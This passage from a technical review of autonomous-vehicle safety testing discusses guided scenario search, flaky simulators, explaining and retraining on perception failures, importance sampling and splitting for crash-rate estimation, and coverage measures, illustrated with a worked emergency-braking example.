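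*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) compared an adaptive search with 11,000 random tests and with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best scenes found so far. The adaptive search covered more of the safety-critical scenes than either alternative. The random tests covered about a quarter of the scenes in each of five categories, but 81% of the tests fell into a single category, apparently the harmless one. If 11,000 tests cover a quarter of the scenes, the whole set has only about 44,000, which a developer with enough computers could run in full.

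*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing* reports that AV-Fuzzer, a genetic search that changes the movements of other road users around Apollo, found a broader range of safety violations than random testing.

A recent comparison outside driving suggests that the type of guidance matters. *TESTNAV* (2026) searches for combinations of input perturbations that greatly reduce a model's performance while changing the input little. It keeps every combination that no other beats on both counts, a set called the Pareto front. It scored 0.704 on a measure of how quickly a search finds this set, compared with 0.510 for random search and 0.557 for a greedy search, which always moves to the best neighbouring combination by a single score. Most of the gain came from keeping a varied set of candidates, which also matters when a vehicle has several separate weaknesses.

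Guided search helps little when failures are common. If 20% of scenes fail, random sampling needs five runs on average to find the first failure. The Apollo tests and the MORLOT replication also show why a guided search needs a random baseline with the same budget and definition of failure. Otherwise a tester can't tell whether the algorithm or the scenario made the failures easy to find.

### Simulators that don't repeat themselves

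All of these searches assume that a scene's score depends on the scene rather than on variation between runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that simulators should in theory repeat a run exactly if the random seed is the same, but several common ones don't. Some of the variation comes from programs that run at the same time finishing in a different order. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) found that a third of the driving scenarios it tested in CARLA were potentially unrepeatable because of bugs, the rendering engine and other causes, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

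If a glitch caused a crash in 2% of otherwise safe runs of the emergency-braking example, only about one in 21 failures from random testing would be genuine, as with the faulty renderer discussed earlier. Cross-entropy would fit its next box to whichever scenes the glitch happened to hit, and the bandit would favour buckets where the glitch happened to occur more often. Random and Halton sampling would choose the same scenes with or without the glitch.

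If a thousand random runs produced 21 failing scenes, running each scene twice more would take 42 runs and remove nearly all the false failures, because a glitch has a 0.04% chance of occurring both times. But this check also discards real failures that occur only some of the time. If the braking system failed in half of the runs of a scene, both repeats would fail only a quarter of the time. Developers would want to know about that fault, so a tester should record how often each scene fails instead of discarding any scene that passes once.

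To catch errors that a simulator makes every time, testers need a second simulator, as in the "digital siblings" approach. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) includes a method that runs a separate search in each of two simulators, then reruns the resulting tests in the other one. Each search gets a quarter of the total budget, to leave time for the reruns.

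## Explaining failures and retraining on them

Once reruns have removed the glitches, the tester has a list of scenes that fail repeatedly. The list gives each scene's parameter values but not the reason it fails. To fix the system, a developer has to work out what the failing scenes have in common, change the software and check that the change helped.

### The table of failing runs

VerifAI's error table already contains the counterexamples. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to analyse such a table. One finds the most common combinations of values for unordered features, such as the car model. The other applies principal component analysis (PCA) to ordered features, such as brightness, to find the direction in which the rows vary most.

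In a PCA of failing scenes, the informative directions are those with the least variation. With every parameter rescaled to run from 0 to 1, 100 failing scenes from the emergency-braking example cover the whole range of lateral offset, but only 20% of the range of wetness, 10% of brightness and 5% of sun elevation. The first principal component therefore points along lateral offset and accounts for 95% of the variance, although offset has no effect on the failure.

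In explaining their method, Dreossi and colleagues call features with large weights "don't cares", meaning that their values matter little to the failure. But in their own analysis of 500 counterexamples for a car detector, the largest weights fell on the first car's position, brightness and contrast, and they concluded that the detector was sensitive to these features. They also counted combinations of features. A forest road with a white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera appeared 13 times, which they took to mean that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads. But one can't tell whether 13 is a lot without knowing how often the same combination appeared in scenes that the detector handled correctly.

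If the system has several faults, the tester should separate the failures they cause before looking for a pattern. Suppose the braking system also fails on every black car, as in the earlier variant of the example, and the table holds 100 failures with black cars and 10 with pale ones. The average brightness across these failures is about 0.09, a value at which the system never fails. A clustering algorithm groups similar rows so that the tester can analyse each group separately.

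Real images don't come with scene parameters that could explain a failure. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) used a simulator to find parameters that describe such failures. They first clustered the failing images by which of the network's neurons contributed most to the wrong answer. For each cluster, a genetic algorithm then searched the simulator for similar images, including some that the network got right. A rule learner used the known simulator settings to describe each cluster, for example as a head turned more than 60 degrees with the light at an angle above 45 degrees. The networks monitored people inside the car, so the results don't show that the method works on road scenes.

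### Rules that describe the failing scenes

A decision tree can learn a rule from a table that holds both passing and failing scenes. The algorithm tries thresholds on every parameter, keeps the one that best separates failures from passes, and repeats the process on each part. A random log of the running example contains too few failures to learn from. The third round of the cross-entropy search is a better source, because about a tenth of its scenes fail. With 1,000 runs from that round, the tree would make roughly these splits:

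| Condition added | Scenes left | Share that fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10% |
| Sun elevation below 1.5 degrees | 306 | 32% |
| Paint brightness above 0.9 | 146 | 66% |
| Wetness above 0.8 | 97 | 100% |

Lateral offset doesn't appear, because no threshold on it separates anything. In words, the rule is that the car fails to stop for a pale car on a wet road when the sun is on the horizon. The tester can write it back into the scenario program by changing three lines:

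```
param sun_elevation = Range(0, 1.5)
param wetness = Range(0.8, 1)
paint = Range(0.9, 1)
```

Every scene from the new program fails, compared with one in a thousand before.

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, did this for SqueezeDet, a car detector, on scenes from Grand Theft Auto V. They wrote four Scenic programs and generated 950 images from each to learn rules. Besides decision trees they used anchors, a method that starts from a single example and looks for conditions under which the prediction stays the same. They then added each rule to its program as a constraint, generated 500 new images and counted the failures. The table shows the best rule for each program:

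| Scene | Failures before | Failures with the rule | The rule, in short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | Car of one model, within 8.84 m |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% | Car within 11.3 m, after 7:30, any weather but "neutral" |
| Cars merging, with the sunrise ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% | Before 8:00 in "neutral" weather, one range of headings, little red in one car's paint |
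| Cars cutting into the lane | 10.4% | 57.3% | Particular models and colours for three cars |

Some of these rules would help a developer. The third matches the glare that Kim and colleagues had built into the scene, and the first shows that the detector did worse on nearby cars, which they had not expected. The last rule is much narrower because it names three car models. If the program draws each of the 14 models equally often, those three appear together about once in 2,744 scenes, so the 950 training images probably included at most one such scene. The rule describes the surroundings of one failure and would miss most of the others. Kim and colleagues report that their failure rules had very low recall, meaning they covered few of the failures in a separate test set.

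### From a pattern to a cause

A rule shows which conditions occur together with failures, but the cause may be something else that changes along with those conditions. The tester can check this by changing one suspected cause and keeping everything else fixed.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline and its angle to it, and a conventional controller steers using those estimates. The plane started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of it and stay there. The tests, run in the flight simulator X-Plane, varied the plane's starting position and angle, the time of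 day, the clouds and the rain. In about 4,000 random runs, the plane met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

Plots of the score against each parameter showed three problems. The plane did badly in the dim light of early morning. It veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where a crossing runway interrupts the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, although the images were bright and sharp. The plane's own shadow moved across those images, whereas clouds made the shadow fainter. The team therefore repeated the clear-sky runs with X-Plane's shadows switched off, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

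When the counterexamples were rerun with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates, every run met the requirement, so the errors came from the network and not from the controller.

The same approach works from a single bad image. In the paper that introduced Scenic, Fremont and colleagues started with a picture of one car in which SqueezeDet reported three, a precision of 33% (precision is the share of reported cars that are real). They wrote programs that each varied some features of the scene and kept the rest, and generated 150 images from each program. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision to 80.3%, while changing only the background raised it to 50.5%. Further variations showed that the car's distance from the camera and the viewing angle also mattered.

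### Retraining between 2017 and 2020

Once the cause of a failure is known, the usual repair is to generate more scenes like the failing ones, add them to the training set and retrain. Fremont and colleagues replaced 400 of SqueezeDet's 4,000 training images with images of cars close to the camera. Precision on the general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall (the share of real cars found) fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. When they instead used cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original failing image, precision fell to 78.7%. They suspect that the network adapted too closely to that one image, so the repair needs varied scenes that share the cause of the failure.

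Another experiment replaced 5% of a 5,000-image training set with scenes in which one car partly hides another. Averaged over eight training runs, precision on such scenes rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, while accuracy on the original kind of image stayed the same. The baseline varied by about 6 points either way between runs, so a developer who retrained only once might not see the gain.

Dreossi and colleagues retrained their detector in several rounds. It started with 98% precision and recall on ordinary test images, made by pasting cars onto road backgrounds, but its precision was only 62% on counterexamples from the same image generator. Adding counterexamples to the training set raised precision on them by 14 to 16 points on average, compared with 5 points for standard image augmentation. The search for counterexamples took longer each round: 6 hours for the first, 14 for the second and 26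 for the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. They treat the longer searches as an informal sign of growing assurance. However, the best detector after two rounds had 99% precision on ordinary images but only 53% on the next batch of counterexamples.

The taxiing study shows how much of a gain can come from better coverage in general. Each new training set was as large as the original one:

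| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set from Boeing | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes (Halton) from the test program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Mostly the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Random scenes that targeted no particular failure accounted for 27 of the 31 points. The targeted set helped at the crossing, though the plane still usually strayed several metres from the line there. On the rest of the runway, the targeted set did worse than the untargeted sets. When the team instead trained the second network further on its old images plus 20% new ones, ordinary scenes gave 85% and scenes from a cross-entropy search for failures gave 82%, while adding more pictures of the failure at the crossing made the system worse, giving only 73%.

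### Retraining in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies retrain networks that plan the car's path directly from camera images. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, inserted a parked vehicle, and a pedestrian who steps out from behind it, into street scenes rebuilt from nuScenes recordings with Gaussian splatting. After each round of training, they measured how often the model failed at four levels of difficulty and generated more scenes at the levels where it failed most.

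Five rounds raised the share of collision-free plans from 39.0% to 76.5% for the model ReCogDrive and from 26.1% to 57.9% for the model AutoVLA. As in the taxiing study, most of the gain came simply from training on the new kind of scene. With the same number of training steps, ReCogDrive reached 75.1% with updated failure rates and about 69% when the new scenes were spread evenly over the difficulty levels.

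These figures come from open-loop tests, in which the model proposes a path for each image but doesn't drive. In closed loop, AutoVLA hit the pedestrian in 35.6% of simulations before this training and 74.9% after it. Two rounds of closed-loop training cut the collision rate to 12.3%.

Luo and colleagues then put three versions of ReCogDrive in a real car on a test track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. A safe passage on the track means that the safety driver didn't have to brake:

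| Version of ReCogDrive | Safe passages in simulation | Safe passages on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 15% | 1 of 5 |
| After open-loop retraining | 43% | 4 of 5 |
| After further closed-loop retraining | 86% | 2 of 5 |

The version that did best in simulation was not the best on the track. Five trials each are too few to rank the versions with confidence. If the first two were equally safe, a difference this large in favour of the retrained one would still occur about 10% of the time. But the closed-loop version also did worse on camera images recorded on the track, where 64.5% of its plans were collision-free, compared with 98.9% for the open-loop version. Luo and colleagues suspect that closed-loop training concentrated on the next step of the path at the expense of the rest.

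### Why the same scenes make a poor retest

Suppose the developer of the braking system retrains the detector on scenes from the narrowed program, then reruns the original nine-line program and finds no failures. This could be because the detector now reports a car in every image. Such a detector would pass every run, because the program always puts a stopped car in the lane, but it would also brake on empty roads.

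Luo and colleagues also retrained ReCogDrive without their control scenes, which were identical except that no pedestrian appeared. Its collision-free rate rose from 75.1% to 94.4%, but its progress in the control scenes fell from 67% to 22% of normal because the model had learned to brake whether or not a pedestrian was there.

The detector may also have learned how the simulator draws a pale car in glare. CARLA calculates every wet reflection with the same approximations, and a network can learn regularities that never appear in real camera images. Relying on them would improve the detector's score when it is retested in CARLA. Training on rendered images can even harm performance on real ones, as it did for the detector PETR.

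Even with a perfect simulator, the retest would cover only the program's grey cars at 45 metres. A detector that has learned this case may still miss a pale yellow car or one beyond the crest of a hill.

The choice of test images can cause a similar problem. *DeepTest* (2017) describes adding artificial rain and fog to images from one recording and retraining a steering network on a random 66% of them. The network was then tested on the other 34% and their unaltered originals. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so many test images probably had a close copy in the training set. *CorrectAD* (2025) presents a system that generates training data to resemble a planner's failures on the nuScenes validation set, and reports the planner's improvement on that same set, so the test images, though real, had already influenced the training data.

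### A sound retest

Before retraining the braking system's detector, the developer would set aside a few car models, some stretches of road, and parameters that the training scenes hold constant, such as speed and distance. The retest would include empty roads as controls, and the developer would run the old and new detectors on the same fresh scenes. If the old detector failed in 20 of 20,000 scenes, and the new one failed in 2 of those 20 and in 6 others, the failure rate would have dropped from 0.1% to 0.04%, but retraining would have introduced 6 new failures.

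A retrained detector needs a new search as well as a replay of the old counterexamples, because the earlier search chose those to defeat the old detector. Dreossi and colleagues found new failures after every round they completed. Testing the retrained detector in a second simulator that can render a low sun would show whether the repair depends on CARLA's rendering.

The extracted rule makes tests on real images practical. At 50 degrees north, an equinox day has about 18 minutes of such low sun. A team could park a pale car on a hosed-down test track, record one approach a minute, and run the old and retrained detectors on the recordings. The old detector ought to miss the car in nearly all of them. If it doesn't, the search found a fault in the simulation, and the retraining didn't fix a failure that matters on the road.

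Luo and colleagues came closest to this standard. They used control scenes and held back 20 street scenes from separate recordings until the end. They also checked that the models still worked on ordinary real images, and finished with a test on a real car. But the held-back scenes came from the same renderer and covered the same range of difficulty as the training scenes, and they used no second simulator. The Scenic, augmentation and taxiing studies retested their models only in the simulator or image generator that had supplied the new training images. The real-car study with image filters tested its retrained network in real rain and glare, but only on the street where the network had been trained.

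## Estimating how often perception failures cause crashes

A developer who has repaired one failure still needs to know how often the system fails overall, for example to compare it with a human driver. The developer can't estimate that rate from a list of counterexamples, because a guided search looks for failures regardless of how rare they are on the road. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, object that falsification doesn't show how likely each failure is, which developers need to know when they decide what to fix first.

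They estimate the probability of failure under the operational distribution instead:

P = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx.

Here x is a scene, p(x) is its probability density where the vehicle drives, and I(x) is 1 if the system fails in that scene and 0 if it doesn't. If real approaches were distributed uniformly over the ranges in the emergency-braking example, P would be 0.001 per approach. The crash rate per kilometre also depends on how often such approaches happen. A car that came up behind a stopped car once every 20 kilometres would crash about once every 20,000 kilometres.

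The simplest estimate of P is the share of failures among N random runs. Its relative standard error (its typical error as a fraction of P) is √((1 − P)/(N P)). To reduce this error to 10% in the example, the tester needs 99,900 runs, or 69 days at one minute each. If the system failed a tenth as often, the tester would need about ten times as many runs.

### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling draws scenes from a different density q, which visits failures more often, and then corrects for the difference. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the integral unchanged:

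P = ∫ I(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx.

The right-hand side is the average of I(x) · w(x) over scenes drawn from q, where the weight w(x) is p(x)/q(x). The tester runs N scenes from q, adds up the weights of those that fail and divides by N. The result is correct on average if q can produce every failing scene that p can.

Suppose earlier runs suggest that the braking system has trouble with low sun, pale paint and wet roads. The tester samples uniformly from the box with elevation below 3 degrees, brightness above 0.8 and wetness above 0.6. This box contains the whole failing region and fills 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8% of the scene space, so each failure has a weight of 0.008. If 88 of 700 runs fail, the estimated failure rate over the whole space is 0.008 × 88/700, or 0.1%, with a relative standard error of about 10%. Random sampling from the whole space needs over 140 times as many runs for the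 same precision.

If the box matched the failing region exactly, every run would fail with a weight of 0.001, so a single run would give the exact answer. O'Kelly and colleagues describe this ideal sampler and note that nobody can build it, because it requires knowing P in advance.

### Failures outside the box

Suppose the system also fails on every black car, as in the earlier variant of the example. The true rate is then 1.1%, but the box contains no black cars, so the same 700 runs still give 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points. The estimate is too low by a factor of 11. The standard error doesn't reflect this because it only measures how much the estimate would vary if the tester sampled the same box again.

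A milder form of this problem may have affected the 2018 study. O'Kelly and colleagues simulated a test car among five others on a stretch of Californian motorway, with driving behaviour learned from recordings of real traffic. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision, meaning the time until contact if both vehicles kept their current speed and direction, fell below a threshold. The cross-entropy method learned a sampler that boxed in the test car and made the cars behind it about 20% faster. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per 100,000 for a system that steers by camera, with standard errors:

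| Threshold | 50,000 plain runs | 50,000 importance-sampling runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 5.9 ± 1.8 |
| 0.23 s | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 13.0 ± 2.9 |
| 0.24 s | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 19.0 ± 3.1 |
| 0.25 s | 67.5 ± 11.3 | 45.2 ± 13.5 |

Importance sampling had the smaller error bar at three of the four thresholds, but its estimate was lower at all four. At 0.24 seconds, the gap is about 2.5 times the combined standard error. The four rows probably share the same runs, so the lower estimates could be due to chance, but a sampler that undersampled some kinds of failure would produce the same pattern. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports such undersampling in one scenario, where the cross-entropy sampler produced too few of the failures at the two edges of the failing region and too many of a rare kind in the middle.

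A defensive mixture protects against this by drawing a fraction α of the scenes from the suspected failure region and the rest from the operational distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α) (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*). With α at one half, a black car that fails has a weight of 2, and a failure inside the box has a weight of 1/63. In 700 runs, the chance of drawing at least one failing black car is 97%. If that happens, the standard error rises to about 0.5 percentage points, which correctly shows that the rate is still poorly known.

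Dietrich and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the failure probability that holds with a chosen confidence and accounts for the largest possible weight. If the 700 runs happened to include no failing black car, the estimate would be 0.1%, but their 95% limit would be about 2.6%, still above the true rate. They tried the method on a simulated drone, where the learned failure region missed some failures. After a million runs, their limit was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from a standard method and a true rate of about 1.37%.

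### Reaching rare failures in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into several more common ones, and it doesn't need a guess about where the failures are. In the running example, the tester starts with a batch of random scenes and sets a threshold at the score that 10% of them fall below. The method keeps those scenes, copies them to refill the batch and changes each copy slightly at random. It rejects any change that raises the score above the threshold, and accepts the others with probabilities that keep the scenes in proportion to the operational distribution. Then it lowers the threshold and repeats. The scenes kept after three stages are failures, so the estimated failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

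If the scenes at every stage were independent, 2,700 runs per stage, or 8,100 in total, would give a 10% error. In practice the method needs more, because a copy resembles its original until it has gone through several changes, each of which takes a run. The advantage over plain sampling grows as failures become rarer. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million would take six stages and about 32,000 runs under the same assumption, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. But like the cross-entropy search, splitting needs a score that falls gradually towards the failures, and it can miss a failing region that no scene in the batch comes near.

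Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2019) used splitting to test OpenPilot. They call their study the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial driving system. Each CARLA simulation lasted up to ten seconds on a motorway with five other vehicles, and a failure was a time to collision below 0.1 seconds. They estimated about one failure per 10,000 simulations, or one per 1,250 miles. Their reference value came from 160,000 plain runs, which would contain about 16 failures at that rate, so the reference value itself has a relative error of around 25%.

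Splitting reduced the variance of the estimate up to tenfold, but plain sampling was more efficient for events more common than one in a thousand. Norden and colleagues then trained a normalizing flow, a type of neural network whose probability density can be calculated exactly, on the failures that splitting had found. Importance sampling from this flow reduced the variance about 100-fold compared with plain sampling, even after they gave plain sampling extra runs to match the computation used for splitting.

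Some groups of failures involved direct sun and others heavy rain. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera and the perception software reported great uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner made poor use of that uncertainty, relied on an estimate of the car's position that had drifted forwards, and accelerated into the car. A count of crashes "caused by perception" depends on how such cases are classified. The simulated OpenPilot had no radar, although most cars that use it do, so some of these crashes might not happen on the road.

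Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard levels of splitting with a gradual penalty. At stage k, the density of a scene is proportional to

p(x) · exp(−βₖ · max(0, f(x) − γ)),

where f is the safety score and γ the failure threshold. With β at 0, this is the operational distribution. With β at 10, a scene that scores 0.2 above the threshold keeps 14% of its density, while failing scenes keep all of theirs. The method estimates how much total density each stage loses compared with the previous one. Multiplying these ratios together, and then by the share of scenes that fail in the last stage, gives P.

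Each ratio is accurate only if neighbouring stages overlap, so a normalizing flow reshapes each stage into roughly the same bell-shaped distribution. The gradual penalty also lets the method follow the gradient of the score towards failures. Sinha and colleagues suggest using a learned approximation of the simulator when gradients aren't available, which is usually the case in closed-loop tests that include a camera.

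### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure instead of estimating a failure rate. A reinforcement-learning agent adds a disturbance at every time step, such as an error in the measured position of another car. Its reward includes the logarithm of the disturbance's probability and subtracts a penalty if the run ends without a collision, so the agent learns to cause crashes with disturbances that are as likely as possible. Finding one likely failure doesn't determine P, which is the total probability of all failures.

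Diffusion-based failure sampling tries to generate the full range of failures in proportion to their probability. A diffusion model proposes sequences of disturbances, the simulator scores them, and the model trains again on the most dangerous ones. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) reports that this method matched the true distribution of failures more closely than other methods did on five test problems with up to 1,200 dimensions.

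In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied both methods to a commercial driving system for trucks, in a project with Torc Robotics. In their main scenario, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while normally distributed noise distorts the truck's estimate of the vehicle's position. Along the road, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the vehicle, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres.

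| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

When a standard car-following formula replaced the commercial planner, it collided in 40.1% of plain runs, so the simulator wasn't simply too easy. But the percentages for the two guided methods depend on how those methods choose scenarios, so they don't measure how often the truck would crash. Warner and colleagues don't estimate a crash rate, and a truck that crashed on average once in 2,000 such cut-ins could easily complete 2,000 plain runs without a collision.

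The two methods also found very different failures. The average log-probability of the noise was −2,870 in the stress-testing collisions and −1,491 in the diffusion ones, and the latter is about the level of ordinary noise. The runs differ in length, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is so large that the stress-testing collisions would practically never occur under the assumed noise. The stress-testing agent had also settled on one pattern of failure. Of the nine collisions from the diffusion model, Warner and colleagues classed four as unavoidable with the truck's brakes and five as failures of the planner.

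They treat their noise distribution, which they didn't measure from a real sensor, as an upper bound and argue that a truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe as the simulated one. The argument accounts for the size of the errors but not how long they last. Persistent errors can do more harm than independent ones, as with the missed stop signs, so a sensor with smaller but longer-lasting errors could be more dangerous than the assumed one.

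### Models of perception errors

The truck study did not render camera images. Its noise distribution is a simple perception error model, a statistical model that takes the true positions of all objects and returns a list of objects that the perception software might have reported. Such a model takes far less computation than rendering every image and running the detector, so testers can simulate many more drives. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2023) combined a perception error model with adaptive importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare collisions in emergency braking.

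These models lose information when they leave out the causes of an error. In the running example, the detector has about two seconds, or 40 images at 20 per second, to see the stopped car in time. Suppose it misses the car in all 40 images in the failing 0.1% of scenes and never misses it in the others. The recorded miss rate is then 0.1% per image. If the error model draws each miss independently at that rate, the probability of 40 misses in a row is 10⁻¹²⁰, and the estimated crash rate is effectively zero.

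Modeling misses as persistent solves part of the problem. A hidden Markov model, for example, switches between a state in which the detector works and one in which it fails, and tends to stay in its current state. Fitted to the same data, it could reproduce the correct crash rate of 0.1%. But it would spread the crashes over all scenes, including dry roads at noon. In a region where roads are wet 40% of the time instead of 20%, the true rate would double, but the model would still predict 0.1%.

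The tester could also make the miss rate depend on sun, paint and wetness, but fitting the model would then require data on pale cars in low sun on wet roads, which recorded drives rarely contain. Piazzoni and colleagues (2023) fitted separate hidden Markov models to the nuScenes dataset for different positions around the car and different degrees of occlusion. Such models can capture the effect of a blocked view, but they would also need lighting as an input to capture failures that depend on glare.

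*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, without perception errors by giving it the true positions of all surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights. The simulator sets the frequency of dangerous behaviour by other road users to match crash statistics, then raises it during testing and corrects for the increase. After about 6,000 test episodes, *TeraSim* estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware, compared with 1.86 per million miles for an average human driver. The Autoware estimate has no published error bar. It reflects planning alone, so it would probably be higher with a detector that made mistakes.

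*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect of missed hazards without simulating individual drives. Its model car moves at random between eight states, such as fast driving between junctions with a hazard ahead, at rates taken from recordings of human drivers. If perception has a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing each hazard, and planning is otherwise perfect, the car has a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours. Missing a tenth as many hazards cuts the accident rate tenfold.

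This result depends heavily on how often a missed hazard leads to an accident. In the recordings, fast driving between junctions turned into braking about 170 times an hour. If the car spent only a tenth of its time in that state, it would meet around 155,000 such hazards in 9,100 hours and miss 155 of them. A 0.1% chance of an accident over that time then implies that fewer than one miss in 100,000 leads to an accident. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that some accident parameters might be impossible to measure accurately, and they vary such parameters to see which ones matter.

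### When the assumed distribution is wrong

An importance-sampling estimate is unbiased only with respect to the operational distribution that the tester assumed. In the running example, the rate is the product of three probabilities, so an error in any of them carries over in full:

| Assumption | Rate per approach |
|---|---|
| Original program | 0.1% |
| 40% of roads are wet when the sun is low, instead of 20% | 0.2% |
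| 25% of stopped cars are very pale, instead of 10% | 0.25% |
| The sun is below 1.5 degrees in 2.6% of approaches, instead of 5% | 0.05% |
| All three changes | 0.26% |

The 2.6% is the share of daylight with the sun that low on an equinox day at 50 degrees north. The tester can fill in this table without new simulations by reusing the 700 runs from the box with a new p(x) in each weight, although the error bar grows if the new distribution favours scenes that the sampler rarely drew.

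The distribution behind the OpenPilot estimate shows how much such choices can matter. Norden and colleagues drew the height of the sun uniformly between 0 and 90 degrees. At 50 degrees north, the sun never rises above about 63 degrees, so nearly 30% of their simulations place it higher than it ever gets there. The sun is below 10 degrees in 11% of simulations, compared with 17% of daylight there on an equinox day, so failures in low sun probably count too little. Their formulas also put rain of at least 70, on CARLA's scale of 0 to 100, in 42% of simulations. If rain that heavy falls during 4% of real driving, the estimate gives failures in heavy rain about ten times too much weight. Norden and colleagues warn that their method can be systematically biased when the base distribution is inaccurate.

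Like the original program, simulators almost always vary physical parameters independently, so combinations such as low tyre grip, late braking and poor visibility don't occur with a realistic frequency, according to Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) in *Simulating the Unseen*. They also consider time to collision unreliable for measuring absolute risk unless it is very close to zero, because many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. That objection applies less to the OpenPilot study's threshold of 0.1 seconds.

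Sinha and colleagues suggest using distributional robustness when the distribution is uncertain. The tester defines a set of plausible distributions around the assumed one and reports the highest failure probability in the set. If each of the three probabilities in the running example could be up to twice its assumed value, the highest failure probability would be 0.8%. This doesn't help with conditions the program leaves out, such as hills, because their assumed probability is zero and doubling it doesn't change it.

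## Measuring coverage and deciding when to stop

A test campaign ends when the budget runs out or when the tester decides that more runs would add too little. Testers often justify that decision with a coverage figure. Coverage can mean the share of the scene space tried, the share of failing scenes found, or the share of failure types found.

These figures can differ widely. In the variant of the emergency-braking example where black cars also cause failures, a cross-entropy search can sample across the whole scene space in its first round and still find only the pale cars in low sun. That is one of the two kinds of failure and at most 9% of the failing scenes (0.1% of the scene space out of 1.1%). A tester who doesn't already know every failure can calculate only the coverage of the scene space.

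Kinds of failure are hard to count even after a search has found them. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) describes a genetic algorithm that caused twice as many collisions in Baidu's Apollo as random testing did. Its failures were also more diverse, as measured by the average distance between the lists of numbers that define the tests. But tests that are far apart can fail for the same reason. In the running example, two failing scenes with the stopped car at opposite ends of its offset range have the same cause.

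### Cells, combinations and gaps

The simplest measure of scene-space coverage divides the range of each parameter into intervals and counts how many of the resulting cells contain a test. Ten intervals for each of the four parameters give 10,000 cells. Simulating the centre of every cell takes 10,000 runs, or about a week at one minute each, and achieves 100% cell coverage. The system fails in none of these runs, because it fails only at sun elevations below 1.5 degrees, the lowest value in the grid.

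The numbers in this example were chosen to show the problem, and a slightly finer grid would find failures. With 11 intervals per parameter, the lowest sun elevation is 1.36 degrees, and 22 of the 14,641 runs fail. Drawing a random point inside each of the original 10,000 cells would also work. Twenty cells would each have a 50% chance of producing a failure, and all twenty would miss only about once in a million attempts.

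Testers can save runs by covering combinations of only t parameters at a time. For t = 2, every interval of one parameter has to appear together with every interval of every other parameter. In the example, 100 well-chosen runs are enough for that, and 1,000 are enough for t = 3. The table assumes that the tester draws a random point inside each chosen cell, except in the first row:

| Scenes | Runs | Chance of at least one failure |
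|---|---|---|
| Centre of every cell | 10,000 | 0% |
| Random point in every cell | 10,000 | over 99.99% |
| Every pair of intervals | 100 | 10% |
| Every triple of intervals | 1,000 | 75% |
| Independent random scenes | 100 | 9.5% |
| Independent random scenes | 1,000 | 63% |
| Independent random scenes | 2,995 | 95% |

Covering all pairs does hardly better than random sampling here, because the failure depends on three parameters.

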